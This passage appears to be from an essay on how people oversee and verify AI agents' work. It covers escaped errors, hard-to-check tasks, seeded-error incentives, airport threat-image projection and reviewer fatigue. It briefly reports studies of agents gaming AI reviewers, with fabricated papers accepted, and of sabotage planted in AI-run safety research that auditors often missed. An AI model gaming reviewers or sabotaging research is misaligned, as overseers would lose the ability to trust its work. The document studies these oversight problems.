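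*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a more optimistic argument. When a person and an AI look for the same hazards, one gets through only if both miss it. If the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, and their misses are unrelated, only 6% get through. The paper cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

The argument depends on people and AI missing different things. If the person misses half of the hazards that the AI misses, 15% get through instead of 6%. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands found signs of this kind of overlap between its testers and the automated check. The calculation also assumes that the person looks for hazards independently, but a reviewer who starts from the agent's finished answer doesn't do that.

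Counting escaped errors also ignores how serious each one is. In the example, 20 of the older agent's errors escape per 1,000 outputs, compared with eight of the better agent's, so the better agent does more harm only if each of its escaped errors does, on average, more than 2.5 times as much harm. This could happen because an error that looks right may go unnoticed for longer, while other people build on it, and because organisations tend to give better agents more important work. If each escaped error wastes one hour for the older agent and three for the better one, the better agent's errors waste 24 hours in total and the older agent's waste 20.

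More work can also cancel out the improvement. In this example, escaped errors increase once the volume of work grows by more than 2.5 times. The last column of the table below shows the result of a tenfold increase in work.

| | Older agent | Better agent | Better agent, ten times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors made | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 2 | 20 |
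| Errors that escape | 20 | 8 | 80 |
| Hours lost at one hour per escaped error | 20 | 8 | 80 |
| Hours lost at three hours per escaped error | 60 | 24 | 240 |

A tenfold increase in volume may still be worthwhile, since 10,000 useful reports with 80 errors among them could be much more valuable than 1,000 with 20. Someone who receives a single report is also safer, because the chance that it contains an escaped error has fallen from 2% to 0.8%.

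The total number of failures matters more when each one can do severe harm. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) makes this argument about patent examination, court filings and peer review, where anyone can submit work and AI makes it easier to produce. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito's analysis is theoretical, and one month's surge proves little about the long run, but the surge does show that applications can increase much faster than an office can train examiners.

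The table assumes that the catch rate stays at 20% when the work grows tenfold. If the reviewers get no more hours, they will have a tenth of the time for each output. Their catch rate would then drop to about 2% under the search formula that Lijo uses, and 98 errors would escape instead of 80. The increase is modest because they were already missing most of the errors. Cutting review time does more harm where review had been working well. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

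An organisation may not notice the extra errors, because it mostly learns of the ones its reviewers catch. Naito notes that institutions respond to the errors they observe. In the example, a company that moves from the older agent to the better one and takes on ten times the work will see the errors its reviewers catch fall from 80 to 20, even though the errors they miss rise from 20 to 80.

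## Checking work that has no quick test of correctness

Market forecasts, research plans and choices of treatment are hard to verify, meaning that no quick, inexpensive and decisive test can settle whether they are correct. By contrast, a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, and a developer can run a program to see whether it crashes. Even a skilled reviewer who checks such hard-to-verify work carefully may still not know whether it is any good.

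### Where the difficulty comes from

Experts sometimes disagree about what a good answer looks like. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the experts who graded professional work for GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Reviewers of research papers aren't much more consistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, on two occasions sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

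The result may also arrive too late to help the reviewer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) contrasts a compiler error, which a programmer sees within milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which can take years to succeed or fail. By then so much else has changed that a bad result may not mean the analysis was bad.

Checking can take as much expertise as doing the work. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied how well specialists check the long reports that AI research agents write. In a pilot, people were slower and less accurate when a report was even slightly outside their own field. For example, someone who specialised in training language models by trial and error struggled with a report on how those models retrieve documents. The few people who can check a report properly may therefore be the people whose time the agent was supposed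 to save.

Omissions are easy to miss because nothing on the page points to them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text, then gave the papers to a range of AI reviewing systems. Together the systems found 93 errors, and all seven they missed were deletions. One deletion removed the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. Its absence should make a careful reader wonder whether the authors had reported only the results that looked best, but none of the systems pointed this out. Litvak didn't test human reviewers, who might have missed it too. AI-written reports also do little to help readers spot gaps. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for such reports, they scored particularly badly on stating what they covered, left out and assumed.

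The agent may also have seen evidence that the reviewer never sees. If it reads 200 web pages and cites 15, a reviewer who checks every citation learns nothing about the other 185. A trace may list those pages, but reading them all would mean redoing the research.

### From proof to strategy

The table ranks some common kinds of work by how much a quick check can settle.

| Work | What a quick check can settle | What it leaves open | When a mistake usually shows |
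|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant | At once, if a step is wrong |
| Tested code | Whether it passes the tests | Requirements nobody tested, and security | Seconds to months later |
| Sourced factual brief | Whether a source says what the brief says | Whether the sources are right and complete | When someone looks, or never |
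| Research design | Whether the calculations are right | Whether the study can answer its question | After the study, often months later |
| Medical or legal judgement | Whether the facts and rules are right | Whether another choice would have served this person better | Months or years later, if at all |
| Strategy | Whether the figures behind it are right | Whether it will work | Years later, mixed up with everything else that happened |

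A single document often spans several rows. A legal opinion, for example, contains citations that anyone can look up and a judgement that only an experienced lawyer can assess. Catalini, interviewed in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, calls software "special" because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests. Much of the evidence on how people review agents' work comes from software, so it may make reviewing look easier than it is in other fields.

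Even factual briefs are harder to check than they seem. *NewsBench* (2026) asked experts to judge whether claims in AI-written news reports were true. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.39, on a scale where zero is the level expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. One report stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A reader who knew that restrictions had been expiring could easily miss the error.

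### Mathematics as the easy end

No mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, removes much of this problem. Mathematicians write their definitions, the statement they want to prove and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. As Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026), people can also export a proof and check it independently, so they don't have to trust its author, human or AI.

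Lean can therefore certify proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take 197 days to read at one line per second without a break. Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

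Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The AI often writes that statement too. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it. Translation errors can be easy to miss. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the writer declares the numbers as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A statement containing such a subtraction may be much easier to prove than the original problem, and Lean will accept the proof. To catch this, a mathematician has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is still far less work than reading the proof.

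Much AI-written mathematics comes without code that a computer can check. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with such code, which left roughly 400 for specialists to read. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Lean would reject a wrong sign that broke a step in a proof, but it might accept one in the statement of the theorem.

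### What experts miss at the hard end

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report the experiment that Lijo re-analysed, which they ran in 2023 with 758 business consultants and GPT-4. On work that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. The researchers also designed a case to be too hard for GPT-4, in which consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes. Consultants with AI finished that case faster too, but on average they were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. Those who had GPT-4 but no training were right 70.6% of the time, about ten points more often than those who also received a short introduction to prompting.

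GPT-4 is now obsolete, so we can't learn much from the experiment about which tasks today's agents get wrong. But many of these consultants didn't recognise a wrong answer, even though they solve this kind of problem for a living.

More recent studies have tested reviewers whose only job was to check. In the main DeepFact study, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in their fields. The students proposed research questions, chose the AI-written reports they felt most confident about checking, and judged 40 claims in each. They knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. These tests used 143 claims with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error. The students were confident in their answers, but they judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly. They therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true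 claims they judged correctly.

The planted errors may have been harder or easier to spot than natural ones, but natural errors were also common, as 27% of the claims without a planted error lacked support. The rate across a current agent's whole report is probably lower, because Huang and colleagues chose claims for being important and risky, and the reports came from older systems.

Reviewers do no better with research by people. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper. Of these reviewers, 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and a short training course helped only modestly.

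A research plan is even harder to judge than a finished paper, because nobody has the results yet. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up on a study in which experts had rated AI-generated research ideas above ideas from human experts. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, which took 103 hours on average, and had other experts review the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The overall score of the AI's ideas fell from 5.4 to 3.4 on a ten-point scale, and that of the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The human ideas finished with the higher score, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. Correcting the experts' first impression took more than 4,000 hours of work. The AI's ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, and current models may well have better ones.

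Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. To get the best reviewers possible, they had the papers' original authors grade what the agents wrote. These reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them scores of two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their conclusions didn't follow from their evidence. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data and failed. It then concluded that nothing inside the model could help, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called "a huge leap".

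The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models may also do better. But judging the papers took a lot of expertise. The reviewers had spent months on the same question, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each one needed days of an expert's time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that an ordinary reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question could establish whether an AI's finding is correct, new and useful.

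AI safety research has the same problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that human and AI auditors each found, at least partly, only about half of the flaws deliberately planted in records of AI-run research.

### Why people stop checking this work first

Reviewers have less reason to keep checking when errors take longer to find. In the search model that Lijo uses, if an error takes two hours to find instead of five minutes and nothing else changes, the break-even error rate rises from 0.85% to about 20%. A manager who checks an agent's strategy papers only when it seems worthwhile would then not start unless they expected a serious error in about one paper in five.

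A review that finds no flaws is also weaker evidence than a passed test. Suppose half of an agent's reports contain a major flaw and there are no false alarms. If a test catches 95% of the flawed reports, a report that passes has only about a 5% chance of being flawed. If a reviewer catches a third of them, as the 203 peer reviewers did, hours of review reduce that chance only from 50% to 40%.

When work has no quick test of correctness, often nobody finds out whether the reviewer was right. If a manager rejects an agent's plan to enter a new market, the company will never know how the plan would have turned out. If the manager approves it without reading it and sales are poor two years later, people can blame the economy, a competitor or the sales team. People are even less likely to trace a failed strategy to a skipped review than a software crash to a skipped test, since the crash may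 come the next day. Careful reviewers also rarely see proof that their care helped.

A reviewer who does object may not get a better report either. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers. When a reviewer criticised the basic design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the study. This made the papers more defensible but harder to read, which meant more work for the next reviewer.

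Claude Code users still reject many of the agent's plans, but doing so mostly requires knowing what they want, whereas rejecting a market analysis requires knowledge of the market. The evidence that checking lapses sooner on work with no quick test of correctness is mostly indirect. The most direct evidence is from the DeepFact pilot, in which people concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse as the report went on.

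### Verification as a limit on growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that this difficulty will limit how much the whole economy gains from AI. Their model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate it is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so this cost falls as computing power grows. Agents take over a task when it costs less to automate than to pay a person. The cost to verify the agent's work is

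wage × feedback delay ÷ experience,

where the wage and experience are the reviewer's and the feedback delay is how long the outcome takes to become clear. The delay counts even if the reading takes only an hour, because the reviewer remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost, because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. But experts are also expensive. If one reviewer has twice the experience of another and earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

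People can afford to verify a task if the cost is below what Catalini and colleagues call the verification budget, the most that anyone is willing to pay for the assurance. Together, the two costs divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap for agents to do | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive for agents to do | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

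Strategy work enters the runaway risk zone as agents become able to do it cheaply. An agent can write a persuasive plan that improves this quarter's figures but causes harm that takes years to appear. Companies will be tempted to use such work unchecked because they keep the savings while others bear much of the harm.

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can do 30% of tasks and people can check 40%, the gap is minus 10 percentage points. If computing power then raises the agents' share to 90% while the share people can check stays the same, the gap becomes 50 points. Even when the gap is negative, some of the agents' work may go unchecked, because the tasks that people can check may not be the ones that agents do. In the first case, if people could check only five-sixths of the tasks that agents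 can do, 5% of all tasks could already be automated without being checked.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, agents' work adds to productive capacity only if it is verified. The rest uses up resources and creates hidden risks. They warn of a "hollow economy" in which output soars but its usefulness doesn't, and write that the value AI can create is "strictly capped" by the capacity to verify its work.

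The two cost curves alone don't establish that conclusion. If people could always verify half of what agents did, ten times as much agent work would mean ten times as much verified work. Growth would slow, because output in the model also depends on human judgement, but it wouldn't stop. Catalini and colleagues argue for a stronger limit: the verified share shrinks as agents produce more than reviewers have time to check, and unverified work drains the economy's capital. If the share fell from 50% to 5% while agent work grew tenfold, the amount of verified work wouldn't grow. How fast the share falls is an empirical question. *When AI Makes Execution Cheap Verification Captures the Value*, a commentary on the paper, sensibly treats the model as a "disciplined scenario engine" that produces predictions to test.

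### Whether checking will get cheaper too

One objection is that AI can make work easier to check as well as easier to do. The best system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 planted errors for about four cents each. Mathematics was hard to check, but it has already become easier because people spent years building Lean. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues more generally that if work is hard to verify only because nobody has invested in tools for evaluating it, it should get easier to verify as the tools improve.

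Better-organised reports would also help reviewers, who have to find the main claims, locate the evidence for each and work out the author's unstated assumptions. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author who sets all this out once saves every later reader from reconstructing it. Catalini and colleagues expect that more work will become verifiable with tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can follow.

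Specialists can check better with help. After the students in the DeepFact study had judged the claims alone, they rechecked them in three rounds, each time with an AI agent's verdict and evidence. Their score on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9%, though some of the improvement may have come from rechecking the same claims. In the first of these rounds, the students corrected none of the claims that both the student and the agent had initially got wrong, which made up about 11% of the test claims.

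The price of AI review also excludes the time people spend assessing its comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers to find those 71 errors, and Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were right. If a person needs five minutes to assess each comment, the ten papers will take about 43 hours. Someone also has to judge which comments matter most. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same flaws as the human experts, but mixed the most damaging ones in with minor complaints.

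Using several AI reviewers helps less than using several people if the AI reviewers all notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. Agents can also learn to get high scores from an AI reviewer. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that agents had made up without running any experiments, and another in which rewording a paper without changing its science changed its score.

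Another objection is that people never verified most strategy anyway. Boards approved executives' plans long before AI, and peer reviewers missed most major errors in papers by human scientists. An agent's unverified plan may be no worse than the consultant's plan it replaces. This is a good reason not to hold agents to a standard that human work usually doesn't meet. But human advisers produce plans slowly and can lose their reputation or job over a bad one, so replacing them with an agent increases the number of plans and weakens the incentive to be careful.

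Catalini's own account also contains a tension. In the interview with Farsight, he dismisses most appeals to human taste and judgement as "cope", because AI keeps turning unstructured material into something people can measure. If so, people should also be able to check more work. But they may measure a substitute for what they care about. For example, a company can count the customers an agent's sales campaign brings in this month without knowing whether those customers will regret buying.

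### Two hours with a market analysis

Suppose a company that makes cargo bikes asks an agent whether it should start selling them in Denmark. The agent writes a 12-page report with 120 factual claims and recommends opening a shop in Copenhagen. A manager has two hours to review it. The table lists some statements from this hypothetical report and what the manager could do about each.

| Statement | Possible check | Time | What the check settles |
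|---|---|---|---|
| Danes bought 30,000 cargo bikes last year, according to a trade association | Open the source | 3 minutes | Whether the association reported that figure |
| Sales have grown by 9% a year since 2021 | Redo the calculation | 5 minutes | Whether the arithmetic is right |
| Rivals' customers complain mostly about batteries | Read a fresh sample of customer reviews | 30 minutes | Whether the pattern is plausible |
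| No rival offers leasing | Search for one | 15 minutes | That the claim is false, if a rival turns up |
| Buyers will pay 10% more for a longer warranty | Offer it to some of them | Weeks | Whether those buyers paid |
| The company should open a shop in Copenhagen | Weigh the reasons | No fixed time | Whether the reasons are good, but not whether the shop will succeed |

The manager could spend the first ten minutes, before opening the report, listing what it ought to cover and what would change the decision. Without that list, the agent's choice of topics will probably shape what the manager looks for. The manager then spends 15 minutes reading the report and marking the claims that the recommendation depends on. Suppose there are six, including the market's size and growth. While still fresh, the manager spends the next 40 minutes tracing them to their original sources and redoing the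 calculations.

The manager spends the next 30 minutes checking ten claims picked at random from the other 114. If the report were as unreliable as the claims in the DeepFact study, two or three of the ten would probably lack support, and the manager should send the report back. The manager then spends 20 minutes searching for things the report left out, such as a rival that does offer leasing or a new rule on bike subsidies, and five minutes writing down what nobody has checked.

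If the manager finds no errors, they know that the six key claims match their sources. The random sample supports a much weaker conclusion, because finding no errors in ten claims only lets the manager say with 95% confidence that no more than 28 of the 114 are wrong. This assumes that the manager recognises every error in the claims they check. If they recognise only 60% of errors, the same result is compatible with about 43% of the claims being wrong.

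The search for omissions might turn up a single overlooked rival that changes the recommendation, but finding none in 20 minutes shows only that no overlooked rival was easy to find. The manager also still doesn't know whether the agent read something unfavourable and left it out. Checking the remaining 104 claims at three minutes each would take more than five extra hours, and the manager would still not know whether people in Copenhagen will buy the bikes.

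## Keeping reviewers attentive

A manager may follow a careful two-hour plan for checking one market analysis but abandon it by the tenth, after the previous nine have seemed fine. Organisations mostly respond by telling people to be careful. Mitchell and colleagues point out that guidelines and interface messages tell users to "double-check" an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing it. Reminders often fail. Lawyers kept citing invented cases in court filings after years of headlines about the problem, and people in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the defects despite a warning in their instructions. Watching reviewers isn't enough either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites an experiment in which people found more targets when a camera recorded them, but the rarity of targets hurt their performance as much as it did without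 the camera.

Money looks more promising, because people often skip checks for the sensible reason that checking doesn't pay them.

### Why paying for accuracy gets more expensive

If a company pays a reviewer for every correct output, it has to pay more as the AI improves to keep careful reading worthwhile, because reading less often changes whether an output is correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, they conclude that a rational company might delay adopting a better AI, use it unsupervised and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

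Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. The AI errs with probability p, and the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, e is also the chance of catching an error that is there, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. An output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it. If the company pays R for each correct output, the reviewer expects to gain

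R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

This is largest when e = Rp. The company must therefore pay 0.5/p per correct output to hold effort at 0.5, the level at which the reviewer catches half of the errors.

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct output | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | About 1 million |

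The reviewer's effort costs only 0.125 per output in every row. The reviewer earns nearly all the money for outputs that the AI got right by itself.

Yin and colleagues show that if pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer is risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p as p approaches zero. Paying for a random sample of outputs doesn't avoid this. Under more complicated accuracy-based rules, the payment must still grow without limit, though perhaps much more slowly.

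One important assumption is that the reviewer can never lose money. At an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of 500 for each missed error would produce the same effort as the reward of 500, and the reviewer would pay only 0.25 per output on average. Few employees would accept such a fine, but the threat of dismissal or a professional sanction works in a similar way.

The proof for complicated rules also assumes that the company keeps the same rule as the AI improves. A company that changed its rule could pay less. At the same error rate, it could keep the reviewer's effort at 0.5 for an average of about 0.5 per output by paying a prize of about 824 for each batch of 1,000 outputs without a mistake. But somebody would have to check all 1,000 outputs to know whether the reviewer had earned the prize.

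### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to plant known mistakes, or seeded errors, in a small share of the work and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The reviewer doesn't know which tasks contain a seed. In the same simple model, effort now settles at

e = share of tasks seeded × bonus.

With 5% of tasks seeded and a bonus of 10, the reviewer's effort is 0.5. The reviewer corrects half of the seeds, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task. The company pays this amount whether the AI errs in 10% of outputs or 0.1%, because the AI's error rate isn't in the formula.

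Seeding makes it affordable to keep reviewers attentive, but doing so can still cost more than it is worth. Over 1,000 tasks, the company pays 250 in bonuses and also has to make 50 seeds. If the AI errs in 0.1% of outputs, those tasks contain about one real error, and the reviewer has about a 50% chance of catching it. The company would do better to stop reviewing unless a real error does more than about 500 units of harm.

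Reviewers must also be unable to tell seeds from real errors. If they could recognise every seed at a glance, they would collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. If they can only partly tell which tasks are seeded, their effort falls less. For example, if they think an ordinary task has a 4% chance of being seeded instead of 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

The most convincing errors to plant are the AI's own past mistakes, already found and corrected, but a good agent makes few of them. A company can also put errors into correct outputs, though judging how large to make them takes care. A careful reviewer may reasonably accept a ticket price that is a cent out, and anyone would notice one that is $1,000 out. Resemblance to real mistakes matters less in work such as proofreading, where finding a mistake takes far longer than fixing it.

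A seed must never reach whoever uses the work. For a report, the company can keep the original and restore it after the review, whatever the reviewer decided. With agents, a colleague or another agent may copy a figure from the seeded draft before the company restores the original, so the company should put seeds only in copies that only the reviewer reads. Permission prompts are easier to seed because the company can change just the displayed text, as Anthropic did with its testers.

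Open-ended work is the hardest to seed with errors. Someone can easily change a sales figure in a plan to open a shop in Copenhagen, but to plant a bad judgement they must know what a good one would be. A company that seeds only the easy errors encourages its reviewers to check figures rather than judgements.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated reviewers, who responded to money as assumed in the model or, in one variation, 25–75% as strongly. Real people are less predictable. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) paid 180 people to identify distorted photos with the help of an AI's suggestions. They didn't use seeds. One group earned six pence per correct answer. The second earned three pence per correct answer, plus three more if they had chosen to work it out themselves. The third also earned three pence, plus six more if they had worked out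 the answer themselves on a photo where the AI was unsure.

People without a bonus accepted the AI's suggestion 50.5% of the time. The flat bonus cut this to 13.0%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Some people admitted that when they already agreed with the AI, they chose to "solve" the photo only for the money. The targeted bonus cut acceptance to 19.9% and raised accuracy to 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues found this gain statistically significant after weighting some participants more than others, but with 60 people per group, an effect size of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. The gain was larger on photos that people could read better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. People with the targeted bonus also reported more mental effort and finished fewer photos.

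The drop in acceptance is far too large to be chance, so money does change whether people defer to an AI, but whether their work improves depends on what they are paid for.

### Two decades of fake bombs

Airports have used seeded errors for at least 20 years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. An officer who presses the alarm button learns immediately whether the threat was fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* describes a European airport where the officer then has to inspect the same bag again without the fake, in case it hid a real weapon. EU rules require retraining for officers who miss too many fakes, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. The scores also predict how well officers find real weapons carried by undercover testers.

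*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't, and officers said it made the job more engaging. But airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways, and US performance data are secret. According to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) found the fakes effective at keeping officers vigilant but not much help in designing training.

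US airport checkpoints did badly in a government test even though TSA policy already required airports to report their officers' scores on seeded fake images. Auditors tried to get prohibited items through checkpoints at eight airports, and Inspector General Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling". The auditors were testing whole checkpoints, including the machines and procedures, so the failures don't show that the images had no effect on the officers.

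Convincing seeds are hard to make, even after years of practice. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 X-ray images with fake threats inserted. The officers judged that about 34% of the airport's images had a visible flaw or showed something unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% when the system put the threat in a bag and 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray. Officers at this airport found 88% of the fakes, but some may have been easier to spot than a real weapon.

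Seeding errors may also fail to help reviewers find other kinds of error. In the laboratory experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a rare letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding one seeded display for every three ordinary ones, a far higher rate than airports use, raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%. In another, students searched for both letters but the seeds contained only one of them, and detection of the other letter didn't improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they saw most often in the seeds. If the same is true of reports, seeding wrong prices would help reviewers catch wrong prices but wouldn't help them notice that the agent had overlooked a discount.

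### Making people think before they accept

A product can also make people think without paying them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed many. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs were more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking.

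Companies that sell agents will therefore tend to remove the designs that protect users if they choose designs by asking users what they like. Airport officers like seeded images, perhaps because the fake bombs give them something to find, which suggests that people don't dislike every such measure.

Answering first can also make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found the AI less useful. Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 outputs right, and answering first raises the share of errors people catch from 40% to 60% but also raises the share of correct outputs they wrongly overrule from 1% to 3%. They would catch ten more errors but overrule 19 more correct outputs. Answering first is therefore most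 useful when a disagreement leads to a further check instead of an immediate correction.

A reviewer's agreement with an AI is also weaker evidence than it seems. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and others in which radiologists with an AI tool did no better on average than those without it, even though the AI alone beat about three quarters of the radiologists. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also overlooked that the AI was using the same information they were, so when its prediction matched their view, they counted the same evidence twice.

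Making reviewers pause seems to help less than asking them a different question. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites work in which people still missed rare targets more often even when they were forced to wait before responding. In another experiment it cites, the effect of rarity disappeared when researchers asked people which item looked most like a target, rather than whether a target was present. But the effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target. Asking a reviewer to name the claim most likely to be wrong may therefore get them to look at the right claim, but they could still wrongly accept it.

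All these experiments involved a single image or suggestion. An agent may take forty steps and write thousands of words, so a reviewer who must first work out their own answer to the whole task loses most of the time the agent saved. A quicker substitute is to first write down a rough figure or a list of what the answer should cover. None of these studies tested this on an agent's work.

### Fewer reviews, breaks and a second person

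Evidence from people using AI agents supports asking for their review less often. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. Neither result comes from an experiment comparing many small reviews with a few large ones. Making reviews larger also has limits, since people in the DeepFact pilot did worse as they got further into a report.

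The evidence that breaks keep reviewers attentive is surprisingly weak. EU rules require airport officers to take a ten-minute break or rotate to another position after 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes a one-hour laboratory test in which one group took a break every 20 minutes and another worked straight through. Both groups maintained their performance. In a four-month field study, officers worked for up to an hour, and their detection fell over time only when they inspected many images per minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30–40 minutes.

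The pace of work may matter more than its length. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, reports an earlier checkpoint study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that doctors reading mammograms mostly improved as they went on, and suggests that this is partly because they can look at each image for as long as they need. A person reading an agent's finished report can also take their time, but someone whose agent stops working until they click "yes" is more like a checkpoint officer with a queue of passengers, under pressure to decide quickly.

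Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who supervise agents and training them to recognise fatigue. None of the studies discussed here tested either measure on people supervising agents. Rotation is also harder with agents than in airport baggage screening, because a new reviewer has to learn what the agent is doing and why, while a new officer doesn't need to know anything about the previous bag.

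Another option is a reviewer who gains nothing from approving the work. In the seeding example, suppose the AI errs in 1% of outputs and each catch, real or seeded, causes a delay in the reviewer's own task equivalent to losing two units. The reviewer's effort then falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. A separate reviewer wouldn't lose those two units, but would still need a reason to look for errors and would know less about what the user wanted. A second person can also make the first one careless, as when the Delaware lawyer relied on a paralegal to check citations. Even in picture searches, where two people can look at the same thing, a second searcher reduced the misses caused by rarity in some studies but not in others.

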